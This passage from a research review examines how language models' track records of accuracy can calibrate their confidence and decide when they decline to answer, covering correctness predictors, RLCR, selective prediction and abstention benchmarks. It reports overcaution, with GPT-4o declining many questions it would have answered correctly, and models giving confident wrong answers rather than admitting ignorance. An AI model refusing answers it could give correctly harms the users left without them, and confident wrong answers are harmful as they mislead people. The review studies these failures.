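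Han and colleagues compared this with two other targets. One gave the same figure to all the questions in a group of similar difficulty, and the other was a random number. These are the expected calibration errors, in points, for two models with 13 billion parameters. C-Eval and XieZhi are collections of Chinese exam questions, and CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge:

| Training target | C-Eval | XieZhi | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
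|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random figure | 27.9 | 22.6 | 27.1 | 25.4 |
| One figure per difficulty group | 24.2 | 19.9 | 26.8 | 21.8 |
| Success rate on each question | 17.4 | 7.8 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The group figures were at most four points better than random numbers, while the success rates were 8 to 15 points better. This seems to count against targets based on groups, but the groups were based on difficulty rather than subject, and the paper gives little detail on how they were formed. Domain accuracies might have done better or worse.

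The training helped much less on collections of questions other than the one used for training. After training on C-Eval, a model's C-Eval answers were right 48.9% of the time when its confidence was above 65%, compared with 33.8% for all its answers. After training on XieZhi instead, its confident answers on C-Eval were right only 38.7% of the time. In school mathematics, confident answers were right 46.3% of the time after training on mathematics and 33.6% after training on CommonsenseQA, compared with about 31% for all answers. Han and colleagues conclude that the method still works outside its training domain, but by these figures it lost most of its benefit there.

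### Learning from other models' histories

A developer could also train a second model on the record and leave the answering model alone. This would be a poor choice if a model had special access to its own chances of being right. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, researchers tested whether models have such access by training language models to predict which answers were right. They collected several models' written answers to MMLU questions and had another model grade them against the correct ones. A predictor read the question, the answer and the name of the model that wrote it, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. Each answering model's history provided about 10,000 graded answers for training.

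The researchers trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict their own results and each other's. They did this once with the answers visible and once with only the questions. The table shows how well the predictions separated right answers from wrong ones:

| Whose answers | Predictor | AUROC, question only | AUROC, question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen's | Llama | 0.732 | 0.784 |
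| Llama's | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama's | Qwen | 0.753 | 0.875 |

Qwen was better than Llama at predicting both models, whereas each model should have been the best predictor of itself if self-knowledge mattered. When the answer was visible, Qwen probably did better mainly because it knew more of the correct answers. With the answer hidden, the two models were almost equally good at predicting Llama. The paper emphasises a different measure, the share of correct predictions, which was 77.6% for Llama predicting itself and 78.2% for Qwen predicting Llama. That measure is not very informative here, because Llama got 78.3% of MMLU right, so always predicting a correct answer would have scored about the same.

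Five smaller models, tested without any training, also showed no consistent advantage in predicting themselves. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of all five. It predicted Mistral 7B's results with an AUROC of 0.844, while Mistral's AUROC for predicting its own was 0.633. Some trained pairs of small models showed a slight advantage for self-prediction, but others showed the reverse.

Since a predictor doesn't need to be the model that gave the answers, it can learn from several models at once. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on the combined histories of eight models and compared it with versions trained on only one. They also tried a cheaper method that requires no training. It finds the five most similar past questions and puts them in the prompt, along with the answers given and whether they were right. These are the results for predicting two of the eight models on MMLU:

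| Predictor | ECE, Llama 3.1 8B | AUROC, Llama 3.1 8B | ECE, Gemma 3 27B | AUROC, Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.160 | 0.805 | 0.160 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-8B, five past examples | 0.166 | 0.785 | 0.155 | 0.726 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.161 | 0.833 | 0.166 | 0.725 |
| Qwen3-32B, five past examples | 0.103 | 0.862 | 0.119 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on that model's history | 0.017 | 0.857 | 0.037 | 0.811 |
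| Qwen3-8B, trained on eight histories | 0.023 | 0.890 | 0.029 | 0.865 |

The past examples lowered the larger predictor's expected calibration error by about five points but did not help the smaller one. The researchers think that a model needs a certain level of ability to benefit from the examples. Unlike the replayed game in REHEARSE, these examples came from questions similar to the one at hand, which may be why they improved discrimination as well as calibration. But the method is slow. The larger predictor took about 2.6 seconds per answer, compared with an eighth of a second for the trained one.

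Training on a history worked much better than showing examples from it. Across all eight models, the predictor trained on the combined histories had an ECE between 0.014 and 0.030. Predictors trained on a single history were almost as well calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.026 compared with 0.024. The other seven histories mainly improved discrimination, raising the average AUROC from 0.825 to 0.866. Part of that gain could come simply from having eight times as many training examples. A single-history predictor trained for longer, until it began to overfit, still did slightly worse than a combined one, but this doesn't rule out that explanation because longer training adds no new examples.

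Calibration also depended on the batch size, the number of examples the predictor processed before each weight update. The ECE was 0.025 with a batch size of 16, 0.146 with 1 and 0.102 with 128. A developer could therefore train on a good record and still get poor calibration because of the batch size.

### How much of this is the model's own record?

The researchers removed parts of the input to see what the predictors relied on. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single-history predictor that saw only the question had an AUROC of 0.735. Adding the letter of the chosen option raised this to 0.810, and adding the full written answer raised it to 0.857. Since chance is 0.5, the question alone accounts for about two thirds of the improvement over guessing, and the answer accounts for the rest.

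Removing the answering model's name from a predictor trained on all eight histories mattered less, lowering AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847 and leaving the ECE unchanged. This version received the option letter but not the written answer, so it couldn't identify a model by its style. On MMLU at least, the predictor seems to have learned mostly which questions are hard for models in general and which answers are likely to be right. Moran and Whiting found something similar when models judged themselves. These general patterns make the predictor useful, but learning them is different from learning that one particular model is weak on drug interactions.

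It also means that a developer can apply the record of older models to a new one. The predictor had an ECE of 0.017 for Phi-3-mini and 0.029 for Qwen3-32B, although it was trained without answers from either. A company that replaces its model every few months could use such a predictor from the first day, while it collects grades for the new model. The risk is that the older models' record will miss any weakness that only the new model has.

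The predictor transferred less well to a new kind of question than to a new model. When the researchers used the MMLU predictor on TriviaQA, it ranked answers by their likelihood of being right almost as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.896. But its probabilities matched the actual accuracy less closely, with an ECE of 0.105 compared with 0.023. The researchers then fitted a correction curve to about 700 graded TriviaQA answers, 5% of the total, which reduced the ECE to 0.031.

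The researchers also used the predictor to decide which of Llama 3 70B's answers to withhold. They compared methods by *coverage*, the share of questions answered, when no more than 5% of the answers given were wrong. The combined predictor's coverage was 30.0 points higher than that of Llama's own token probabilities and 10.8 points higher than that of a single-history predictor. Llama's own probabilities were a fairly weak baseline, with an AUROC of only 0.584, so the second comparison better measures what the other models' histories add.

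### Far from the training questions

A model that has learned to predict its own accuracy may be using what it learned about how often it succeeds on that kind of question, or it may be using an internal signal of how firm its answer is. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) describes an experiment designed to distinguish the two.

The study used ten fairly small models with downloadable weights and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering, each model saw a question and its options and had to predict the probability it would give to the correct option. Whole topics appeared only in the test, so a model might train on other areas of medicine and then face questions about ophthalmology.

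Before training, the models' stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy on the test topics. Afterwards the correlation was 0.73, and it rose for every model on every dataset. The first figure is based on a percentage that the model wrote, while the second is based on the output of a probe like Miao and Ungar's, which Yax and colleagues trained together with small changes to the model's weights. Models can contain information about their accuracy that their stated confidence doesn't reflect, so some of the improvement may come from using a probe to read it. The training also left the altered model unable to answer questions, so a developer would have to run the original model alongside it.

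Yax and colleagues then compared the trained confidence with *output consistency*, which measures how strongly a model's probability is concentrated on one option:

consistency = 1 − H / log(M)

M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which measures how spread out they are. Consistency is 0 when the probabilities are equal and 1 when the model is completely certain. Suppose a model puts 97% on one of four options and 1% on each of the others. Its consistency is about 0.88 whichever option it prefers, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is correct and 0.01 if it is not.

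On arithmetic, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). On medical questions, consistency had the stronger correlation, at 0.94 against 0.81 for accuracy. The model's confidence on the medical questions never fell below the chance rate of 25%, although it got many of them wrong almost every time. It firmly preferred a wrong option on those questions and was often highly confident in its answers.

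Yax and colleagues explain the difference by how close the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic test used easy multiplications, and the models had trained on easy additions and harder multiplications. The medical test covered different specialties from the training questions. To check this, they tested every trained model on all the datasets. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence followed accuracy on arithmetic questions but consistency on science and medicine. When they were trained on science or medicine, it followed consistency on all the datasets.

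The same pattern appeared among individual questions. The researchers used an embedding model to measure how far each of 38,581 test questions was from the nearest training questions. Confidence matched consistency rather than accuracy more closely as this distance grew, with a correlation of 0.49. Models learned to follow consistency early in training. Their knowledge of their own accuracy came later and stayed limited to questions similar to the training questions.

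Consistency and accuracy overlap a great deal, since a competent model is usually right when its answers are consistent. In science and medicine, the trained confidence's correlation with consistency was on average only 0.12 higher than its correlation with accuracy, so it was still useful there. The study left out larger models, written answers and step-by-step reasoning, any of which might change how closely confidence tracks each one.

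Yax and colleagues compare the two signals to knowing yourself from the inside and knowing yourself as an observer would. A track record is the observer's kind of knowledge, and in their experiment it didn't transfer to other domains. This matters for a developer who trains a model on its history record and then uses it for drug questions. Suppose the nurse's model has learned that its familiar-looking history answers are right 97% of the time and its unfamiliar-looking ones 69%, as in the earlier odds calculation. If it applies these figures to drugs, its average confidence will be 83%, although it is right only 50% of the time. It will still rank the familiar drug answers above the unfamiliar ones, so its AUROC on the drug questions will stay at 0.8.

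A curve fitted to graded drug answers could lower the two figures to 80% and 20%, much as the small sample of trivia answers corrected the MMLU predictor. It could not identify the 10 familiar-looking drug answers that are wrong, because the model repeats those answers on every run, just as it does the 40 that are right. To catch the wrong answers, the developer needs either grades for very similar questions or a second source of knowledge, such as a stronger model or the drug label.

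### Medicine and law

Consistency can still be a useful thing to teach, especially if the developer first checks what it is worth. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B to state confidence based on how well their answers agreed:

1. The model answers each question ten times, and a program finds the most common answer and the share of runs that gave it.
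2. For each dataset, the researchers work out how often the most common answer is right at each level of agreement.
3. That accuracy becomes the target, with a small random amount added so that the model doesn't just memorise a few figures.
4. The model trains on the question, the most common answer and the target.

On MMLU-Pro, for instance, agreement in eight of ten runs might correspond to an accuracy of only 35%, which would also be the approximate target. Steyvers and colleagues contrast this with the earlier arithmetic experiment, in which all questions of a type shared one target. Their own target combines a signal about the individual question with a track record, because agreement varies by question and past accuracy on the dataset determines the target for each level of agreement.

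They trained on MMLU-Pro, school mathematics and trivia, then tested the models on medical questions (MetaMedQA), legal questions (LegalBench) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). In a second version, the model also practised choosing which of two questions it was more likely to get right. The results for GPT-4.1 mini were as follows:

| Test questions | ECE before | ECE, confidence training | ECE, both tasks | AUROC before | AUROC, confidence training | AUROC, both tasks |
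|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Legal | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Misconceptions | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Training on both tasks clearly helped in medicine and law, and accuracy hardly changed, so better answers can't explain the gains. Some of the improvement in calibration may come from a general drop in confidence. Steyvers and colleagues had removed many questions on which all ten answers agreed, which made the training sets harder than the originals. Training on harder questions could lower a model's confidence everywhere, which would improve calibration wherever the model had been overconfident. A general drop might also explain why calibration didn't improve on TruthfulQA, where the ECE was already low. But a uniform drop wouldn't raise AUROC, so the models must also have learned something about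 individual questions.

Training on more varied questions seems to help. When the models trained only on comparing pairs of questions, training on a single dataset brought little or no improvement on the others and sometimes made performance worse, while training on all three together transferred better. Learning to compare two questions also didn't improve the confidence models stated in single answers, and learning to state confidence in single answers mostly didn't improve their comparisons.

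Even after training on both tasks, the average gap was 15 points in medicine and law, compared with 4 to 8 points within the three training datasets. The model had no record in medicine or law, so the difference gives a rough idea of how much graded answers from those domains might narrow the gap.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

All the methods so far set the targets before training. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces an answer and a confidence, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The program always scores the current model's answers, so the record stays up to date as the model improves.

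One such method, RLCR, scores each response by z − (c − z)², where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score is p² − (c − p)². The model can raise this score by answering more questions correctly or by bringing its confidence closer to p. In theory, a model trained this way on a mixture of subjects should learn to be less confident in subjects where it is less accurate.

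Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that this works less well in practice. After they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath, a hard test, than on the easier Math500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Confidence again changed too little with difficulty, even after training designed to prevent this.

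Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the confidence models state before reinforcement learning begins. In the three models they examined, fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 50%. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model tries. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem but nearly always states 95%. Its expected score is about −0.52, and stating 20% would raise it to 0.04. But if the model almost never states 20%, it almost never receives the better score. Wang and colleagues prove that the push toward or away from any confidence level is at most proportional to how often the model states it.

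Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of ordinary training before the reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question 50 times, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between the success rate on that question and its own grade. If 30 of the 50 attempts are right, the right ones get (0.6 + 1)/2 = 80% and the wrong ones get (0.6 + 0)/2 = 30%. The targets still average 60%, which preserves the model's record on the question. Unlike the success rate alone, they also train the model to distinguish its good attempts from its bad ones. The researchers then select equal numbers of responses for each target, so that the model learns to state low and middling figures as well as high ones.

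They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on eight sets of mathematical questions and eight others, which included trivia, reading comprehension and logic. The last two columns give the correlation between the model's average confidence on each set and its accuracy there:

| Training | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, other | Correlation, mathematics | Correlation, other |
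|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 14.5 points | 31.2 points | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 8.6 points | 18.2 points | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.73 |

The first round of training also lowered the average ECE of four other reinforcement learning methods, both in mathematics and elsewhere. The correlations come closest to showing whether training has taught a model where it is weak, and in mathematics they suggest that it nearly has. However, each correlation is based on only eight sets of questions, and it does not measure whether confidence is too high or too low overall, so a model that was 20 points too confident on every set would still score a perfect 1.

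Outside mathematics, the larger problem was the model's overall level of confidence. Before this training, its ECE on the other questions was 46.9 points. CalibSFT alone lowered ECE to 25.5 points but also reduced AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61, so the model became less confident but worse at picking out its errors. Adding RLCR improved both measures, but ECE was still 18 points, about twice that in mathematics, where the model's answers had been graded.

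## Whether the record improves the choice of when not to answer

Confidence that is 18 points off can still help decide which answers to withhold, but only if wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones and the cutoff is set in the right place. A record of past accuracy by domain can help with both the ranking and the cutoff.

### Where to set the threshold

In *selective prediction*, a system answers when its confidence passes a threshold and declines otherwise. Its *risk* is the error rate among the answers it gives. Lowering the threshold raises *coverage*, the share of questions answered, and usually raises risk too. The *risk-coverage curve* plots risk against coverage for every threshold, and a lower curve is better.

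The right confidence threshold for answering depends on the penalty for an error. Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one loses c points, and declining to answer scores 0. If the chance of being right is p, the average score for answering is p − c(1 − p). This is above zero when p is greater than c/(1 + c), so if a wrong answer loses 3 points, the system should answer only when it is more than 75% confident.

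The nurse's model, which is right on 90 of 100 history questions and 50 of 100 drug questions, then scores as follows:

- If it states 70% everywhere, it answers nothing and scores 0. (Answering everything would score 140 − 180 = −40.)
- If it states its domain accuracy, it answers only the history questions and scores 90 − 30 = 60.
- If it also uses familiarity, it adds the 50 familiar drug questions, 40 of which it gets right. They bring in 40 − 30 = 10 points, for a total of 70.

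In the last case, coverage is 75% and risk is 20/150, or about 13%.

### One threshold, different error rates

Adjusting confidence for domain accuracy can't change how the drug answers rank against each other, but it can move all of them past the history answers in the ranking and so change which answers the system withholds first.

Suppose familiarity is as good a sign of a right answer in history as it is for drugs, so that 74 history answers look familiar and 72 of those are right. A model that uses only familiarity then has 124 familiar answers, of which 112, or just over 90%, are right. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, the threshold is 90%, so the model gives all 124. It gets 3% of the history answers and 20% of the drug answers wrong, and scores 112 − 108 = 4. A model that also uses its past accuracy in each domain withholds the drug answers, because 80% is below the threshold, and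 scores 72 − 18 = 54. If a wrong answer lost only 3 points, both models would answer the same questions, so the record would not improve the choice.

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained BERT, an early language model, to find answers in passages from one collection, SQuAD. They then tested it on equal mixtures of SQuAD questions and questions from one of five other collections. When BERT gave an answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only about 45% of the time on the other collections.

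They then trained a second program, a calibrator, to predict whether an answer was right, using the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. They trained the best version on graded answers to questions from SQuAD and one other collection, but never on the collection they tested it on.

| How the system chose what to answer | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
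|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | 48% | 21% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD answers only | 54% | 27% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD and another collection | 56% | 29% |
| Perfect ranking of the same answers | 75% | 67% |

Without passage length as an input, the best calibrator's coverage at 80% accuracy fell to 52%. Kamath and colleagues note that passage length differs greatly between collections, so the calibrator may have used it partly as a rough label for the domain. The calibrator's advantage over raw probability nearly disappeared when all the test questions came from one source, as we would expect if it mainly corrected the ranking across domains.

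In the same study, training the answering model on graded examples from the new collection gave a better risk-coverage curve than training the calibrator on them. A developer with a few thousand graded drug answers might therefore do better to use them to improve the model than to teach it when to decline.

### Groups that a threshold can harm

Raising the threshold can even lower accuracy in a weak group. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied older image and text classifiers on five datasets where a misleading shortcut works for most cases. For example, patients with fluid around a lung usually have a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to detect the tube and miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

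On MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, declining to answer half of all cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. In a set of celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the classifier declined more, because its most confident answers for that group were the most likely to be wrong. When Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate in every group, declining raised accuracy in all of them.

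Finding this problem requires counting the right answers at each level of confidence within the worst group of photographs, as in the curves that developers fit to each domain. A single accuracy figure for that group would not have revealed it. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) also lists unequal effects on small subgroups among the limitations of declining to answer when confidence is low.

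### Guarantees for each group

Some newer methods use graded answers to choose the threshold, so that the error rate will very probably stay under a chosen limit. For each possible threshold, they count the errors among the answers that pass it and work out how high the true error rate could plausibly be. They pick the threshold that lets the model answer the most questions while keeping that figure within the limit. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) offers this kind of guarantee for the overall error rate among accepted answers.

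Guaranteeing an error limit in every domain takes more graded answers per domain than guaranteeing it in one. With a 10% limit on errors and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, a single domain needs 29 graded answers without an error, because a model that errs 10% of the time has a 0.9²⁹ = 4.7% chance of getting 29 right in a row. To cover 20 domains at once, the simplest correction divides the 5% by 20, and each domain then needs 57 answers without an error.

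Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, found that a single threshold broke a 10% limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of groups changed after calibration. Their method sets a threshold for each group and for the whole set, tries the most specific one first, and falls back on the broader one if an answer doesn't pass. These are the results on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, with the mix unchanged:

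| Model | Coverage, one threshold | Trials over the limit | Coverage, group thresholds | Trials over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 11.0% | 47.8% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 9.0% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 9.4% | 8.4% | 3.0% |

The group thresholds kept errors under the 10% limit. Qwen and Llama got only about 2% of their remaining answers wrong, so the method withheld many answers that the limit would have allowed.

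The ARC questions had no subject labels, so Salem and colleagues grouped them as easy, medium or hard by the model's own confidence. The single threshold still failed under a changed mix of questions when they took the difficulty scores from a different model. MMLU-Pro does have subject labels, but the models either declined every question or, in Llama's case, still exceeded the limit by 1.4 points in the worst group. It is still unknown how much coverage a stronger model would lose if the guarantee had to hold for each subject.

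### Whether models act on their confidence

In all these methods, a program outside the model decides which answers to withhold. A model can also decline by itself. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's confidence drives that choice. The researchers asked GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options, and it got 63.7% right. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option for declining, and told the model it was better to be safe than sorry. It declined 56.6% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest rose only to 69.1%.

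Right answers fell from 637 to 300, and wrong ones from 363 to 134. GPT-4o therefore gave up 337 right answers to avoid 229 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. Using its token probabilities to decide which answers to withhold would have worked much better. They reached an AUROC of 0.90 in calibration, and if they ranked these answers equally well, withholding the 566 least confident ones would have left the rest over 80% right.

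Confidence predicted whether GPT-4o would answer far better than anything else Kumaran and colleagues measured. The model was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of 77%, which is the right threshold if a wrong answer loses about 3.3 points. But its behavior changed gradually around that threshold, and a rise of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered the chance of declining by only about 12 percentage points. A numerical summary of each question's topic and wording explained little that confidence didn't already explain, so GPT-4o doesn't seem to have had a separate habit of declining particular subjects.

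To test for cause and effect, the researchers changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B while it was answering. The model declined 28.2% of the questions without a push, 66.5% when pushed toward low confidence, and 7.0% when pushed toward high confidence, so an internal signal clearly affects the choice. However, they derived the push from the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the option to decline, so the push may have directly changed the tendency to decline as well as the model's confidence in its answers.

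Gemma's answers were 59.2% accurate when it answered a third of the questions and 53.7% accurate when it answered nearly all of them. It used its confidence to decide when to answer, but that confidence predicted poorly which answers were right.

Kumaran and colleagues also told models to answer only if their confidence was above a given level. GPT-4o declined more often as the required level rose, but it was far too cautious. It declined half the time when the required level was about 46%, even though its measured confidence was 80%. Gemma hardly responded to the instruction until the researchers reworded it. None of the four models saw a record of its accuracy, so the study can't show whether a record would have improved these choices. It does suggest that, to improve them, a record would have to change the signal the model acts on. Correcting the model's stated confidence afterwards doesn't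 change that signal.

### How often models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 hard factual questions in six domains, including health, law and software engineering. The prompt includes the topic and a statement that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A wrong answer therefore loses 1 point, and answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

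When the test came out in November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. A model that got 39% right in every domain and relied only on that record would have declined every question and scored 0, which would have put it fourth out of 36 models. To score above 0, a model had to pick out individual questions it could answer. Claude 4.1 Opus did this best but scored only 4.8.

The company behind the test also reports what it calls the hallucination rate, which measures how often a model guesses wrongly instead of declining:

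wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

In 2025 this rate was 81% for GPT-5 and 64% for Grok 4. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, removes questions that had become too easy. The lowest rates on it are 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%, so a model doesn't need to know much to have a low rate.

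Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The difference means that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is roughly 57% of the questions it didn't get right. If it had answered every question and got no more of them right, it would have scored 79 − 21 = 58, so declining added at most 9 points. If each wrong answer subtracted 9 points instead of 1, the same answers would score 79 − 108 = −29, and the model would have done better to decline every question.

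Artificial Analysis publishes its results by domain only as colours that rank the models against each other within each domain, so readers can't tell whether models guess more in their weak domains. In the 2025 results, the best model depended on the domain. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

### What penalties change

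Most tests give models no reason to decline. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found that nine of ten popular benchmarks mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". With no penalty for a wrong answer, the confidence threshold for answering is 0, and a guess is never worse than declining.

They propose that each question should include a confidence target t and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for wrong answers. This is the earlier threshold formula solved for the penalty, so a target of 75% gives a penalty of 3. (The paper prints 2, which doesn't match its own formula.) A single model can then do best at every level of caution, because each question includes the target.

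Penalties also change what a record is worth. The table shows the nurse's model again, with familiarity used only for the drug questions:

| Cost of a wrong answer | Threshold | States 70% everywhere | States domain accuracy | Domain accuracy and familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| 1 | 50% | 80 | 80 | 110 |
| 2 | 67% | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| 3 | 75% | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 9 | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

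Without a penalty for wrong answers, knowing the domain accuracy doesn't raise the score, so a developer who cares only about such scores has no reason to collect it. With a penalty of 1 point, the drug answers break even as a group, and only familiarity helps. The domain record adds 50 points when the penalty is 2 and 60 when it is 3. With a penalty of 9, even the history answers only break even, and the model can gain points only if it can distinguish the history answers that are more likely to be right from the rest.

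Developers can build the same incentive into training. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a reward of 0.75 for "I don't know" also sets the threshold at 75%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for declining reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models.

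A model can make fewer errors after such training without having learned where it is weak. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) finds that the apparent advantage of training models to decline comes largely from better answers, and much less from better decisions about when to decline. A fair test would compare methods on the same set of answers. In a test of this kind, the correctness predictor trained on eight models' histories let Llama 3 70B answer many more questions at the same error rate.

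### Right answers that users never see

A system that declines every drug question withholds 50 right answers from the nurse along with 50 wrong ones, which is a serious objection to using the domain record alone. Kamath and colleagues rejected a similar policy of declining every question from outside the training domain. They considered it too conservative because their model still got 40% to 50% of the questions right in most of the unfamiliar collections. A system that also uses familiarity gives the nurse 40 of the 50 right drug answers, along with 10 wrong ones.

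The scoring rule also assumes that a user who gets no answer loses nothing. If declining loses s points, answering is better when p − c(1 − p) is greater than −s, so the threshold becomes (c − s)/(1 + c). With c = 3 and s = 1, it falls from 75% to 50%, and answering the drug questions scores the same on average as declining them. A nurse with a pharmacist down the corridor loses little when the model declines, but somebody alone at night with a sick child may lose a lot. An error also does less harm to a user who will check the answer against the drug label than to one who will act on it at once. A domain record gives the chance of an error, but it can't show how much a particular user would lose from an error or from getting no answer.

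Instead of declining or answering confidently, a model can also hedge, leave out uncertain details or ask a question back, as Kalai and colleagues mention. It could say that warfarin and ibuprofen are risky together, which it may know well, and leave out a dose that it often gets wrong. It could also give the full answer with a warning that about half of its answers on drug interactions have been wrong. Users would then still get the right answers, but they would have to take the warning seriously.

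Refusing a whole domain can also keep the record that justified the refusal from being updated. If users never see the model's drug answers, they can't report which ones were right, and the 50% figure may still be in use after the model it was measured on has been replaced. The developer can avoid this by having the model keep answering a sample of drug questions in the background and paying someone to grade the answers.

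## Whether the model or the system around it should apply the record

A developer can keep a current accuracy figure for questions about drug interactions by grading a sample of the model's answers in the background. One proposal is for a program around the model to use that figure to correct the model's confidence, withhold the answer, or send the question to a person or another tool, however certain the model sounds.

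### Why keep the record outside

The best models that Yin and colleagues tested came close to an exact count when they had a full list of correct grades, but a few lines of code can count without error.

A record outside the model is also easier to change. If an update raises the model's accuracy on drug interactions from 50% to 75%, the developer replaces one number in a table. If the model was trained to state 50%, the developer has to retrain it with new targets, which may also shift its confidence on history questions.

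Probably the best reason to have the surrounding system apply the record is that the model may not. A model given its record in the prompt may treat it as a general warning, as the models in REHEARSE seem to have done, or ignore it. A program that withholds every answer below a threshold works whether or not the model responds to the record, and pressure from an impatient user doesn't change the rule.

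### What the model can add

The program has to find the right accuracy figure before it can apply it. Suppose someone asks what a person on warfarin can take "from the cupboard" for a toothache. A filter that looks for the names of two medicines would miss that this is a question about drug interactions, but a model that understands the question would recognize it. However, the developer can use a second language model just to sort questions, so this isn't a strong reason to let the answering model apply the record.

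Long replies are a better reason for the model to apply the record itself. Suppose a reply about warfarin covers both its risks and the usual dose, and the model has been less accurate about doses. The model can put its doubt next to the dose, while a program that attaches one number to the finished reply can't show which part is doubtful.

A model could also explain why it is unsure, but the evidence that this helps people is mixed, and an explanation may need to give users something they can check. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people got advice from an AI system and rated their confidence in their own decisions on a seven-point scale. Their average confidence was 5.78 when the system explained its uncertainty, 5.70 when it explained its verdict, and 5.78 when it gave no explanation. Their reported reliance on the system didn't differ reliably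 either. They were more confident when the system was more certain, so they had noticed its certainty. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with AI systems, explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switches to the AI's answer by 12%.

### MIRROR's four conditions

Wang (2026), in *MIRROR*, compared a model that knows its record with a program that enforces it. The 16 models ranged from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and most had downloadable weights. The experiment worked like this:

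1. Each model answers questions from eight domains: arithmetic, logic, language, facts, procedures, social situations, space and time.
2. A domain counts as weak for a model if its accuracy there is below its own median across the eight.
3. The model receives tasks with two parts, each from a different domain. It can answer a part itself, use a tool or hand the part over.

Wang ran the tasks under four conditions. The model had no information about its accuracy, saw its own scores, or saw the scores with instructions on how to act on them. In the last condition, an outside program used the scores to decide which parts the model could answer. The main measure was the *confident failure rate*:

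weak-domain parts the model answered itself and got wrong / all weak-domain parts

Despite the name, the formula doesn't include the model's confidence. An answer counts as confident if the model gave it instead of using a tool or handing the part over.

The first column of results covers all 16 models. The others come from a subset of 11 and give shares of all parts, in strong and weak domains together:

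| Condition | Confident failure rate | Handed over | Model answered, right | Model answered, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.600 | 10.2% | 32.4% | 57.4% |
| Own scores | 0.605 | 15.3% | 31.0% | 53.7% |
| Scores and instructions | 0.514 | 23.5% | 28.8% | 47.7% |
| Enforced routing | 0.143 | 54.3% | 21.0% | 24.7% |

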